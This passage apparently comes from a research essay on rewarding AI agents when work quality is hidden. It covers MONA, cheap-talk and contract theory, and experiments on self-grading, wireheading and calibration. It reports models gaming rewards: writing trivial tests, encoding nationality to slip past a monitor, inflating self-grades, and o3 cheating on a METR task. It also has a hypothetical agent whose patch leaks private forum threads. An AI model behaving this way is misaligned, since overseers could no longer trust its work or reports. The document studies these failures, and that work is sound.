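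| Weight of the penalty, λ | How often the agent chooses the quick patch |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 82% |
| 0.02 | 99.6% |

A heavier penalty slows the agent's shift towards the quick patch but can't reverse it, because the score still ranks the two patches in the wrong order. The penalty would restrain the agent just as much if the score ranked them correctly.

Developers can also stop training early, while true quality is still rising. On the curve Gao and colleagues fitted for reinforcement learning, true quality peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). The score keeps rising past that point, so developers need some ground truth to find the peak. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a divergence penalty affected true quality much as early stopping did.

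In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action earns credit for rewards that arrive later, so an agent can learn to take a first step whose only use is to corrupt the evaluation of the second. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) weakens this incentive by training the agent at each step on only that step's reward, so later gains can't reinforce the current action. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The overseer gives the non-myopic approval by adding a reward for steps she expects to be useful later, which keeps the agent from becoming short-sighted. The agent can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps look sensible to her in advance.

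In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. It earned a reward for each valid and correct test, and then for each test that its code passed. Nobody scored how much of the problem the tests covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests and code that did little more than satisfy them. It earned a high reward but did poorly on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA version used the same rewards, but the test-writing step got no credit for the code's success. It earned a lower reward but did better on the separate tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer at the start, so that training had something to improve, and they think this affected learning in subtle ways.

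The second experiment used synthetic loan applications. The model rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, while cash flow matched it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model avoided the penalty but still used nationality, by describing the same finances more negatively for some applicants than for others. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, its performance dropped sharply. The MONA model scored about as well as was possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

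The benefit depends on keeping real outcomes out of the overseer's approval. In one variant, Farquhar and colleagues based approval of a rewritten application on the decision a fixed copy of the model then made. The agent learned to signal nationality to the copy, and the hack returned. The overseer therefore has to judge a step by whether it looks good in advance, so the overseer's blind spots remain.

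For the same reason, MONA does not protect against a hack that takes only one step. In the coding task, the model could still write code that recognised the test inputs and returned the expected outputs. The forum agent's quick patch is also a single step that looks good to the developer, so MONA would reward it. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step as large as the overseer can evaluate accurately. They do not recommend the method for today's systems, because it also stops an agent from learning excellent plans that nobody foresees.

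### Why unpaid claims carry little information

If measuring the work is difficult, the overseer might ask the agent how good it is. Economists use the term cheap talk for claims that take no money or effort to make and that the listener cannot check. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that an informed sender whose aims differ from the listener's will in effect report only which of several ranges the truth lies in. This holds in equilibrium, meaning that neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour.

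Suppose an output's quality m is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The agent knows m and sends a message, and the overseer then chooses a score y. Her loss is (y − m)², so she wants the score to equal the quality. The agent's loss is (y − m − b)², so it wants the score to exceed the quality by b, its bias. Let b be 1/20.

Exact reports cannot last. If the overseer believed every number, an agent whose work deserved 0.50 would report 0.55. She would learn to subtract 0.05, and the agent would then have a reason to add more. Coarse messages can last, because exaggerating means jumping a long way up. With three messages, the equilibrium looks like this:

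| Message | True quality | Score the overseer gives |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Poor" | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| "Fair" | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| "Good" | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

An agent whose work has a quality of 0.45 wants a score of 0.50. Calling the work "fair" would earn a score 0.20 too low, and calling it "good" would earn one 0.23 too high, so the agent calls it "fair". The boundary between "fair" and "good" is at a quality of about 0.47, where the two errors are equal.

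For the boundaries to hold, each range must be wider than the one below it by 4b, which is 0.2 here. Four ranges would need a total width of at least 0 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2, but the total available is 1, so the agent can use at most three messages. With a bias of 1/100 it could use seven, and with a bias of 1/4 or more, only one. The widest range is always at the top, so the overseer learns least from the most favourable claim.

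If an agent wants only the highest possible score, its messages convey nothing about the quality of its work. If two messages led to different scores, it would always send the one with the higher score, whatever it knew about the work, so the overseer would have no reason to treat that message as evidence. Training on the overseer's score pushes a system toward becoming this kind of agent. It may report honestly for a time out of habits from earlier training, but the reward does not maintain those habits. If the overseer is slow to adjust, the agent's claims can mislead her until she stops believing them.

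Cheap talk hurts the agent too. In the example with three messages, the overseer's average loss is 0.016 and the agent's is 0.018. If the agent could commit to reporting exactly, the overseer's loss would be zero and the agent's would fall to 0.0025. *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) examines what happens when a sender can commit to a policy in advance. In one example, a professor recommends students to a recruiter, and a third of the students are strong. The recruiter gains 1 from hiring a strong student and loses 1 from hiring a weak one, while the professor gains 1 from any hire. Without commitment, the professor would recommend everyone and the recruiter would hire nobody.

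If the professor can commit to a policy, the best one is to recommend every strong student and half of the weak ones. Half of the recommended students are then strong, which is just enough for the recruiter to follow the advice. The professor earns 2/3 on average and the recruiter earns nothing. With honest letters, each would earn 1/3. Simple learning programs playing the two roles came close to this outcome, averaging 0.54 for the professor and 0.06 for the recruiter. Binding the agent to a reporting policy therefore makes its reports usable, but the overseer may gain almost nothing from them if the agent picks the policy.

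The situation is different when the overseer can check the evidence. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which the informed party can withhold information but cannot lie. In those models, silence can hurt the informed party, because a listener who knows the evidence exists will suspect it is bad. But the forum developer doesn't know that the second file matters, so she can't infer anything from the agent's silence.

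### Menus and delegation

The overseer might learn more by offering the agent a choice of contracts, which economists call a menu. Suppose the forum developer offers two. The first gives a reward of 0.6 whatever happens. The second gives a reward of 1 if the patch leaks nothing over the following year, and nothing otherwise. An agent with the quick patch expects 0.30 from the second contract, so it takes the first, while an agent with the thorough patch expects 0.95 from the second and takes it. The choice shows whether the agent thinks its patch is more than 60% likely to be sound.

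This works because the second contract is worth more to an agent with better work. If it paid 1 for the developer's approval instead, the agents would expect 0.95 and 0.85, so both would choose it and she would learn nothing from their choice. A menu can reveal hidden quality only if some payment depends on something that hidden quality affects. In this example, that is a year of experience with the patch, which takes too long for most training.

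*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a similar way of sorting people. An employer who can't see ability offers a high wage to applicants with a certain level of education and a lower wage to the rest. Able applicants get the education and others don't, provided that getting it is sufficiently harder for the others. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an AI system's willingness to accept human correction might work as a similar signal, since a badly aligned system loses more by being corrected. They also note that a system could fake this signal by inviting correction only where it would lose little.

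Another option is to let the agent decide, within limits. Economists call this delegation, and it can work surprisingly well when the bias is small. The following figures are for the example above, with a bias of 1/20:

| Arrangement | Overseer's average loss |
| --- | --- |
| The overseer ignores the agent and gives every output 0.5 | 0.0833 |
| The agent sends one of three messages | 0.0159 |
| The agent sets the score itself | 0.0025 |
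| The agent sets the score itself, up to a limit of 0.95 | 0.0023 |

When the overseer hands over the decision, the agent exaggerates by 0.05 each time, but the decision draws on everything the agent knows. The limit of 0.95 removes some exaggeration at the top, where there is least to lose. An agent that always wants the highest score would choose 0.95 every time, at an average loss of 0.29. The best limit for such an agent is 0.5, which is no better than ignoring the agent. Delegation therefore suits choices in which the agent has little to gain from going against the overseer, such as how to lay out a help page. The theory also depends on the limits holding, and a capable AI system may find ways around them.

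### Reward functions as incomplete contracts

An overseer also often fails to reward a quality because she has not thought of it. This is one reason why Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare reward functions to incomplete contracts. People writing a contract fail to foresee some circumstances, and they leave out others because covering them would be too expensive or because a court could not verify them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield find that reward designers leave things out for similar reasons, and argue that errors in reward functions are routine and largely unavoidable. Holmström and Milgrom's result then applies directly to AI systems. A designer who can reward a self-driving car for speed but only poorly for being considerate to other drivers may have to reward speed less than she could.

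Human contracts work despite their gaps because outside norms and institutions fill them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine paying a person to carry boxes across a room where a vase, which the contract doesn't mention, is in the way. She walks around it because she knows she would answer to a court, an employer or her own conscience for breaking it. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock it over. They conjecture that any robust solution to AI alignment will have to draw on outside norms in a similar way. For hidden quality, this would mean an agent that understands "fix the export" to include "and keep private threads private". The forum agent may well understand that already, but leaking those threads doesn't lower its reward.

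They also discuss a model by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole in which an agent puts less effort into finding things out if the principal is informed enough to overrule it. A principal can therefore sometimes get a better-informed agent by staying uninformed. If this carries over to AI, a developer who learns enough to overrule the forum agent may give it less reason to open the second file.

Economists' standard remedy for a worker with private information is to sell him the business. He pays a fixed sum and keeps whatever the work earns, so he bears the full cost of his mistakes. If he is indifferent to risk and can afford the price, this removes the problem. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that the equivalent for an AI system is to give it the true human utility function, which nobody knows how to do.

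Other assumptions of these models also fit AI badly. Carlier and Davidson reviewed the principal–agent literature and found that nearly all models assume the principal knows every action open to the agent. Daniel Garrett, an economist they consulted, said it would be easy to write a model in which the principal rewards an outcome without realising that a harmful action also produces it. He thought economists may have paid little attention to this case because the conclusion is so immediate. Carlier and Davidson also looked for models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent, and found only two. They warn against applying the literature's results to new situations, because those results often depend on fine details of the set-up. Their warning applies to the figures in this section, which depend on convenient assumptions such as quadratic losses. The reasoning behind the multitask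 result and cheap talk is more general, since it requires only that the agent responds to its reward and that the reward misses something.

### Promises to an AI system

A developer might also offer a trained system something in return for disclosing faults in its work or in itself. The offer can have an effect only if the system can use what it is offered. Carlier and Davidson suggest that computing time could replace a wage, but a system that is switched off after each task has no obvious way to save what it earns.

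In simulations from 2026, Sreenivas and Larson explored parts of this idea with agents much simpler than today's language models. They let the sender collect a share of the receiver's reward in exchange for its information. The sender disclosed only as much as it had to until its share passed a threshold, above which full disclosure became its best policy. The example of the professor and the recruiter shows how such a threshold arises. The professor gains 1 whenever the recruiter hires a weak student and bears a share s of the recruiter's loss L, so honesty is the better choice once s × L exceeds 1. If the recruiter loses 4 from a bad hire, a share of just over a quarter is enough. If the loss is only 1, as in the original example, no share below 100% is enough. A small share may therefore achieve nothing. The arrangement also works only if the loss eventually comes to light, because otherwise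 it can't be shared. In the simulations, the sender used its position to take much of the receiver's gain.

*Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin et al., 2026) studies an agent that is mistaken about how its actions lead to payment. A contract motivates this agent through the payment it expects, even if it receives something different. In the paper's simulations, a principal who knew the true odds promised such an agent more than she promised an accurate one, paid it less, and was better off. The forum agent knows more about the patch than the developer does, but she knows more about whether she will pay, so an agent that recognises this has good reason to discount her promise.

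Employees may also suspect that their employer won't keep its promises about pay. Holmström observes that firms often reward employees using information that the employees never see, and that firms keep such promises because their reputation in the labour market depends on it. An AI system is less able to judge a developer's reputation, because it may remember nothing of earlier deals and the developer controls most of what it reads, including any evidence that she kept them. Developers also test systems with invented scenarios, so an offer of payment could be invented too. Nor can the system go to court over a broken promise. A developer who wanted to be believed might place the payment with an independent trustee, or publish a record of past deals that later models would encounter in training, but the system would still have to trust the evidence that the trustee or the record exists.

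Even a credible offer can create bad incentives. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider a developer who finds a better reward function and must "buy out" a future system from its original one. They warn that a system that expects a buyout has a reason to put itself in a position to demand more. Paying for disclosed faults creates a similar incentive, because an agent that earns a bonus for each leak it reports can earn more by writing patches that leak.

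## How well systems judge their own work, and what happens when that judgement is the reward

Rewarding an agent for disclosing faults doesn't help if the agent can't see them. So far, the forum agent's 30% estimate for its quick patch has been an assumption. How useful it is to ask an agent about its own work depends on how good such estimates are.

A system is well calibrated if work it rates as 80% likely to be correct is correct 80% of the time. It discriminates well if it rates correct work above incorrect work. Researchers often measure discrimination by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A developer deciding whether to merge a patch needs calibration, but training depends more on discrimination, because an error that shifts every rating equally does no harm.

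### How accurate the estimates are

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues showed that language models can predict which questions they will answer correctly. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, extended the idea to programming. Three models attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark where a task requires edits to about four files on average. Another instance of the same model then reviewed each patch. It could read the code but not run it.

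| Model | Patches that worked | Average stated chance of success | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 |

The reviewers were badly overconfident, and their ratings barely separated good patches from bad ones. The models predicted success slightly better before there was a patch, although with 100 tasks the difference could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that seeing a plausible patch makes the reviewer more confident. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs helped. On one task where the patch failed, a reviewer gave the one-line addition an 85% chance of success, while a reviewer told to look for bugs found that another function would still leave out the new field and gave it 25%. But for GPT, this instruction lowered all ratings by about the same amount, and a simple statistical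 correction improved calibration more.

Agents that build whole products show the same weakness. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build other agents, and found that unsupported claims of completion were a recurring failure.

Models do better on short questions. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and computed the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if correct, 0 if not), so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, close to the single human volunteer's 0.105. But five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score expected from guessing at random and always stating 25%.

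More reasoning generally improved calibration in that test. But in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), all five frontier models were overconfident on 300 prediction-market questions, and extra reasoning made one of them worse calibrated. The kind of question may explain the difference, since a model can fix a calculation by reasoning for longer but can't find out how a future event turned out. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) found that models are most overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. This is a problem for oversight because overseers most need the agent's opinion on hard tasks.

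An overconfident model can still usefully rank problems by how likely it is to solve them. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to choose open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least an even chance of settling. It gave itself an average chance of 62% on the 87 that proved suitable, but settled only nine (10%). Its estimates separated the conjectures it settled from those it didn't with an AUROC of 0.71, and the 17 it rated at 75% or more included four of its nine successes.

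The model made these forecasts before it started work, so they measure how well it predicts its own performance, not how well it judges a finished proof. They also compare different problems, so a model can get a high AUROC by identifying the hard ones, even if it can't distinguish its better attempt at a problem from its worse one. But training compares attempts at the same task, and the forum agent has to choose between two patches for the same bug.

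Developers publish little about how well their models judge their own work. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reviewed reports on recent models from nine families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures in any of them.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

Self-grading would be promising if models could recognise good work more easily than they could produce it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) distinguish three forms of this advantage. It can be computational (checking a finished Sudoku grid is quicker than filling one in), factual (a person may recognise a name they couldn't recall) or aesthetic (a reader may admire prose they couldn't write).

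To study how models judge facts, researchers trained open models on invented ones, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models could confirm a correct answer before they could produce it, and they could still confirm it for longer when training moved on to other facts. But when the researchers replaced a fact with a new version, the models produced the new answer while accepting both versions as correct, so a model grading its own work in that state would approve outdated answers.

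*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measures how much accuracy improves when only the answers that pass a model's check are kept. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and its check accepts 90% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones, it keeps 54 correct answers and 16 wrong ones. That makes 77% of the accepted answers correct, a gain of 17 percentage points. If the check accepts 80% of the wrong answers instead, the gain is only 3 points.

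Across 37 models and nine benchmarks, models gained least from checking their own answers. More accurate models did not gain more, because they were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. Lu and colleagues suspect that recent models already do much of the checking while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for two older families. If they are right, most of the remaining errors are ones the model can't detect.

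A model that struggles with a task is also likely to judge answers to it badly. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that skill at judging closely follows skill at reasoning, especially in mathematics and coding. Training can improve both skills together. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), training a model only to judge its own solutions improved its answers about as much as training it to produce answers.

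### Bias towards its own work

A model that rates its own outputs above those of other models may be biased, or its outputs may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates these explanations by comparing the model's ratings with trusted judgements of the same outputs. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) adds a control for ordinary mistakes by checking whether a judge favours its own wrong answer more often than it favours an equally wrong answer from a comparable model.

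The evidence that models favour their own outputs is mixed. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), judges favoured their own outputs even when they worked through a list of specific criteria, and more strongly when they recognised an output as their own. But in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro judged its own proofs about as accurately (91%) as those of OpenAI's o3 (89%), while o3 was less accurate on its own proofs (81%) than on Gemini's (92%). In Kaddour and colleagues' study, GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than other models', but Gemini preferred GPT's patches to its own.

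Self-preference depends partly on who the judge believes did the work. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* that it disappeared when judges did not know whose work they were rating. Labelling work as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as someone else's lowered it, whether or not the label was true.

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that telling a model it had written a piece of work had little effect on its ratings, but where the work appeared in the conversation had a larger effect. When a model rated its own patches in a fresh conversation, as if a user had supplied them, the AUROC was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when the patch appeared as the model's previous message, and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in a single response. The ratings rose most for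 incorrect patches. The 0.99 is far above any figure in Kaddour and colleagues' results, probably because Khullar and colleagues used an easier benchmark and gave the models the relevant files.

### Not knowing and not saying

An agent that doesn't report a fault may lack the knowledge to spot it, or may have that knowledge and fail to use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separates these cases by inserting the same error into either a user's message or the model's own unfinished answer. If a model recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% of the same errors in its own answer, it has a "blind spot" of 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89%. Tsui attributes the blind spot to training examples in which models hardly ever correct themselves, an explanation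 that doesn't require a motive to hide errors.

Tsui had to insert errors that the models could recognise. Ignorance probably plays a larger part when models miss errors they made themselves, because they caught only 4% to 11% of these even when the errors appeared in someone else's message. *RiddleBench* (2025) found that the reasoning model QwQ 32B flagged its own flawed reasoning 17% of the time and another model's 44% of the time. However, the two sets contained different errors, and QwQ's own may have been harder for it to detect.

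The o3 model's cheating on METR's graphics-processor task was a different kind of failure. METR says ignorance could explain older cases of reward hacking, such as the agent that played a boat-racing game with no idea what its designers wanted. But o3 acknowledged when asked that its plan went against the user's intention, so it had the relevant knowledge but lacked a sufficient reason to act on it during the task. On the tasks where o3 defended its hacks, asking it would have revealed nothing. METR also considers whether models treat such tests as games in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge.

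Nothing depended on o3's answers. An agent might answer differently if its reward depended on them, and testing that requires an experiment that changes only the reward.

### Letting the agent set its own reward

Africa and Ting (2026) ran such an experiment in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* Wireheading means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of doing the task. The name comes from experiments in which rats compulsively stimulated their brains' pleasure centres through electrodes.

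They begin with a proof that wireheading pays. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent always has an action that makes the measured reward 1, whatever it has really achieved. Task-focused work earns at most r on average, where r is below 1. Each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by γ, which is also below 1. An agent that manipulates at every step earns

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ),

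and no behaviour can earn more. An agent that works honestly for one step and then does whatever pays best earns at most

r + γ/(1 − γ).

Manipulation is therefore better than honest work by at least 1 − r. The advantage shrinks as the score for honest work approaches the maximum, but it never disappears.

An agent whose self-grade is its reward can manipulate the measurement by writing "1". If the forum agent graded honestly, it would receive 0.30 for the quick patch and 0.95 for the thorough one, but if it always writes "1", it receives 1 for either. The reward then no longer depends on the patch, so training gives the agent no reason to write a better one.

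Africa and Ting trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. In the control condition, the reward came from an external score. In the "honest" condition, the model also graded itself, but the grade did not affect the reward. In the "selfgrade" condition, the model's own grade was the reward.

On summaries, the average self-grade exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when it was the reward and by about 0.55 when the reward ignored it. The gap of 0.55 can't be a response to the reward, because the grade didn't affect it. The other 0.37 could be, although some of it came from worse summaries rather than higher grades. Llama's accuracy was about 0.05 when its self-grade was the reward, compared with 0.20 in the control condition. The effect was smaller where right answers were clearer. For film reviews, the gap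 was about 0.20 when the self-grade was the reward and close to zero or negative when the reward ignored it. Mistral inflated its grades on arithmetic but still answered 75% correctly.

The figure of 0.55 probably overstates the models' overconfidence. Accuracy on summaries is measured with ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference version, so a good summary in different words can score poorly. The comparison between conditions is more reliable because both use the same measure. The experiment covers only two small models, three tasks and the simplest possible manipulation. Africa and Ting expect that larger models might resist inflating their grades or might inflate them more subtly. They also warn that ignoring the grade in training may not stop a model that understands its position from inflating it, since high self-grades could still influence a developer's decision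 to deploy the model.

### Indirect forms of self-grading

Developers can also use a model's judgement less directly. Self-rewarding language models (Yuan et al., 2024) write several answers, rate them and train on the ones they rated highest. Constitutional AI (Bai et al., 2022) has a model criticise its own answers according to a list of written principles, and uses the results for training. A rubric works similarly, with a list of criteria that each earn points.

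In these schemes the agent has to produce work that the grader will approve, rather than simply write "1". If the grader is reliable, the easiest way to do that may be to do the task well. But if the grader and the agent are the same model, they are likely to miss the same faults. A principle against exposing private data would stop the forum agent's quick patch only if the grader detected that the patch exposes private threads.

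Majority voting avoids grading. In the version that *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) uses as a baseline, the model answers a question several times and trains on a response that gives the most common answer. If the model is right 60% of the time, the correct answer will nearly always win a vote over many responses. If it is right 35% of the time and makes one particular mistake 45% of the time, the mistake will usually win, and training will make it more common. Voting also requires answers that can match exactly, such as numbers, and code patches rarely match.

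Zhao and colleagues (2025) reward a model for its own certainty, which they measure internally instead of asking the model to grade its answer. The reward rises with certainty whether or not the answer is right.

### When reward rises and accuracy collapses

In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) tested the effects of prolonged indirect self-grading. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on grade-school mathematics problems. After each solution, the same model was shown the problem and solution and asked, "Is the answer correct?" The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to "Yes".

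At first, self-grading raised accuracy from about 30% to over 90%, nearly matching a model trained with the correct answers. Self-grading also caught faulty reasoning that an answer key missed. In a separate test, the prompts supplied the correct answer during training and a random one afterwards. Models rewarded for a correct answer, whether by an answer key or by a grader, learned to justify whatever answer the prompt supplied. A model rewarded for reasoning that led logically from the question to an answer mostly ignored the false answers and was right more than 80% of the time.

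But when Rentschler and Roberts continued the original training well beyond its peak, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The agent's solutions became formulaic. It insisted that its conclusion was the only logical one or repeated the final answer many times. It had learned how to get a "Yes" for wrong answers, even though it could influence the grade only through the text of its solutions.

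### Separating the grader from the agent

In Rentschler and Roberts's comparison, freezing the grader as it was before training made little difference to accuracy. A frozen copy can't become more lenient, but it keeps its original weaknesses, and the agent can find them over the course of training. Frozen graders from other companies, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3, didn't remove the problem either, as accuracy still peaked and then declined.

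A grader from another model family helps when the task is only to choose among finished answers. Lu and colleagues found that models gained most from checks by models from other families, and that the gain shrank as the two models' answers became more alike. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges favoured models related or similar to themselves. But choosing the best of ten answers puts much less optimisation pressure on a grader than thousands of training updates do.

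Rentschler and Roberts also averaged the agent's own verdicts with those of three frozen models from other families. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy collapsed as before, because the agent found wrong solutions that most of the four graders would approve.

Ground truth did prevent the collapse. When Rentschler and Roberts showed the grader the correct answer before it judged the solution on 10% of the prompts, accuracy remained stable. At 1%, accuracy declined only slightly. The agent never saw these answers, so it couldn't limit its honest work to the prompts that had them.

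Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the known answers anchor the grader's idea of correctness. The logarithm in the reward may also explain why so few known answers were enough. Suppose a grader without the answer gives a 95% chance of "Yes" to a persuasive wrong solution and 90% to a plain correct one. The wrong solution then earns about 0.05 more. A grader with the answer might give 95% to the correct solution and 0.01% to the wrong one, so the correct solution earns about 9.2 more. Even if the grader has the answer for only one prompt in a hundred, that difference outweighs the gain from persuasion on the other 99.

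Having the work graded in a fresh conversation, by a frozen copy of the agent or by a panel can make the grade more accurate, but the agent can still raise its reward by writing whatever persuades the grader. The external score in Africa and Ting's experiment and the known answers in Rentschler and Roberts's gave the agent less opportunity to do that. Ignoring the self-grade when computing the reward removes the incentive to inflate it, but also the incentive to grade accurately. Training models to make "confessions" about finished work is one attempt to restore the incentive for accuracy.

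The result with 1% of the prompts comes from one small model and from problems with a single correct numerical answer. For the forum, the comparable check is the test that would take the developer until evening. Even if she ran it on only one patch in a hundred, she would have to think to delete some accounts before running it.

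## Rewarding honest reports about finished work

If an overseer eventually learns how the agent's work turned out, she can reward the agent according to how accurate its self-report was. A formula for doing so is called a scoring rule. The best-known one uses the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950.

### Paying for accuracy once the outcome is known

Suppose the agent reports a probability r that its patch is sound. The developer later learns the outcome y, which is 1 if the patch was sound and 0 if it wasn't. The Brier rule pays

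1 − (r − y)².

Let p be the probability that the agent really assigns to the patch being sound. Its average payment is then

1 − p(1 − r)² − (1 − p)r² = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

The report affects only the last term, which is zero when r = p and lowers the reward otherwise. If p is 0.7, an honest report earns 0.79 on average and a claim of certainty earns 0.70. This scheme is incentive compatible, meaning that honest reporting earns the reporter the most.

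Small exaggerations reduce an agent's reward very little. Reporting 0.8 instead of 0.7 lowers it by 0.01, while reporting 95% instead of 30% for the forum agent's quick patch lowers it by 0.42.

Like a menu of contracts, a scoring rule has to base the reward on something that the leak affects, so it needs some ground truth. If the developer counts her own approval as the outcome, and she approves patches like this one 95% of the time, the agent maximizes its expected reward by reporting 95%, and she learns nothing about the leak.

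### Paying for correct work as well

Used alone, the Brier rule can reward bad work. An honest agent earns 1 − p(1 − p) on average, which is highest when the agent is certain, including when it is certain that its work is wrong. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, fix this by adding a point for a correct answer. Their reward is

y − (r − y)²,

and an honest agent earns p − p(1 − p) = p² on average. Since p² rises with p, the agent gains from doing better work as well as from reporting honestly. For the forum agent, the two schemes compare as follows:

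| Patch and report | Brier rule alone | With a point for correctness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quick patch, reports 30% | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Quick patch, reports 95% | 0.37 | −0.33 |
| Thorough patch, reports 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Deliberately broken patch, reports 0% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

If the penalty for inaccuracy counts twice as much as the reward for correctness, an honest agent has an expected reward of p(2p − 1), which is negative whenever p is below one half. On a hard problem, the agent would then do better to give an answer it knows is wrong and report a confidence of zero. The logarithmic rule, which gives ln r for correct work and ln(1 − r) for incorrect work, creates the same incentive however large the bonus for correctness, because its penalties have no limit.

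Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, found that models learn to exploit such rewards. When they rewarded a small Qwen model only for calibration, its accuracy fell to almost zero on all four datasets. On one set of reading questions, doubling the Brier penalty cut accuracy from 63% to 53% on easy questions and from 21% to 10% on hard ones. With the penalty at its normal weight, accuracy was 63% and 20%. Some models trained on the exploitable rewards ended up answering "Unknown" with zero confidence.

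However, the doubled penalty did almost no harm on one set of mathematics problems and reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another. The formula shows when giving up yields more reward, but not whether the model will learn to give up during training.

Damani and colleagues tested their own reward by training Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that required facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions. They measured expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy.

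| Test | Reward for correctness only: accuracy, calibration error | With the Brier term: accuracy, calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions like those in training | 63.0%, 0.37 | 62.1%, 0.03 |
| Six other datasets | 53.9%, 0.46 | 56.2%, 0.21 |
| Mathematics, after separate training | 72.9%, 0.26 | 72.7%, 0.10 |

Discrimination also improved on questions like those in training, with AUROC rising from 0.50, which is no better than guessing, to 0.69. Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward. When the researchers asked the model trained for correctness to analyse its uncertainty, its calibration error fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

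An error of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is still large, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several answers that couldn't all be right. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) also reports that training for accuracy and training for calibration can push a network's weights in conflicting directions, and proposes optimising the two objectives separately.

### Leaving the report unrewarded

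If the developer will never learn the outcome, she could reward the work alone and hope that the agent stays honest. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* They taught a small Qwen model to admit when it had failed an arithmetic puzzle, then trained it in 20 separate runs with a reward only for solving puzzles. The final models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but the share of failures they admitted ranged from 26% to 90%.

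Half of the models admitted failure more often than the starting model did, so training had not consistently made them less honest. The reward did not constrain this behaviour, so tiny differences between runs were enough to change it. In one test, the researchers restarted training ten times from the same saved midpoint and changed only the random sampling. The resulting models admitted between 11% and 88% of their failures.

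They also found a reason to keep the two rewards separate. An admission of failure appears only in failed attempts, so when training makes everything in a failed attempt less likely, it discourages the admission too. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, shielding the admission from this penalty raised the disclosure rate by an average of 19 percentage points. But in larger follow-up experiments, shielding did not reliably make the runs more alike.

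### Confessions

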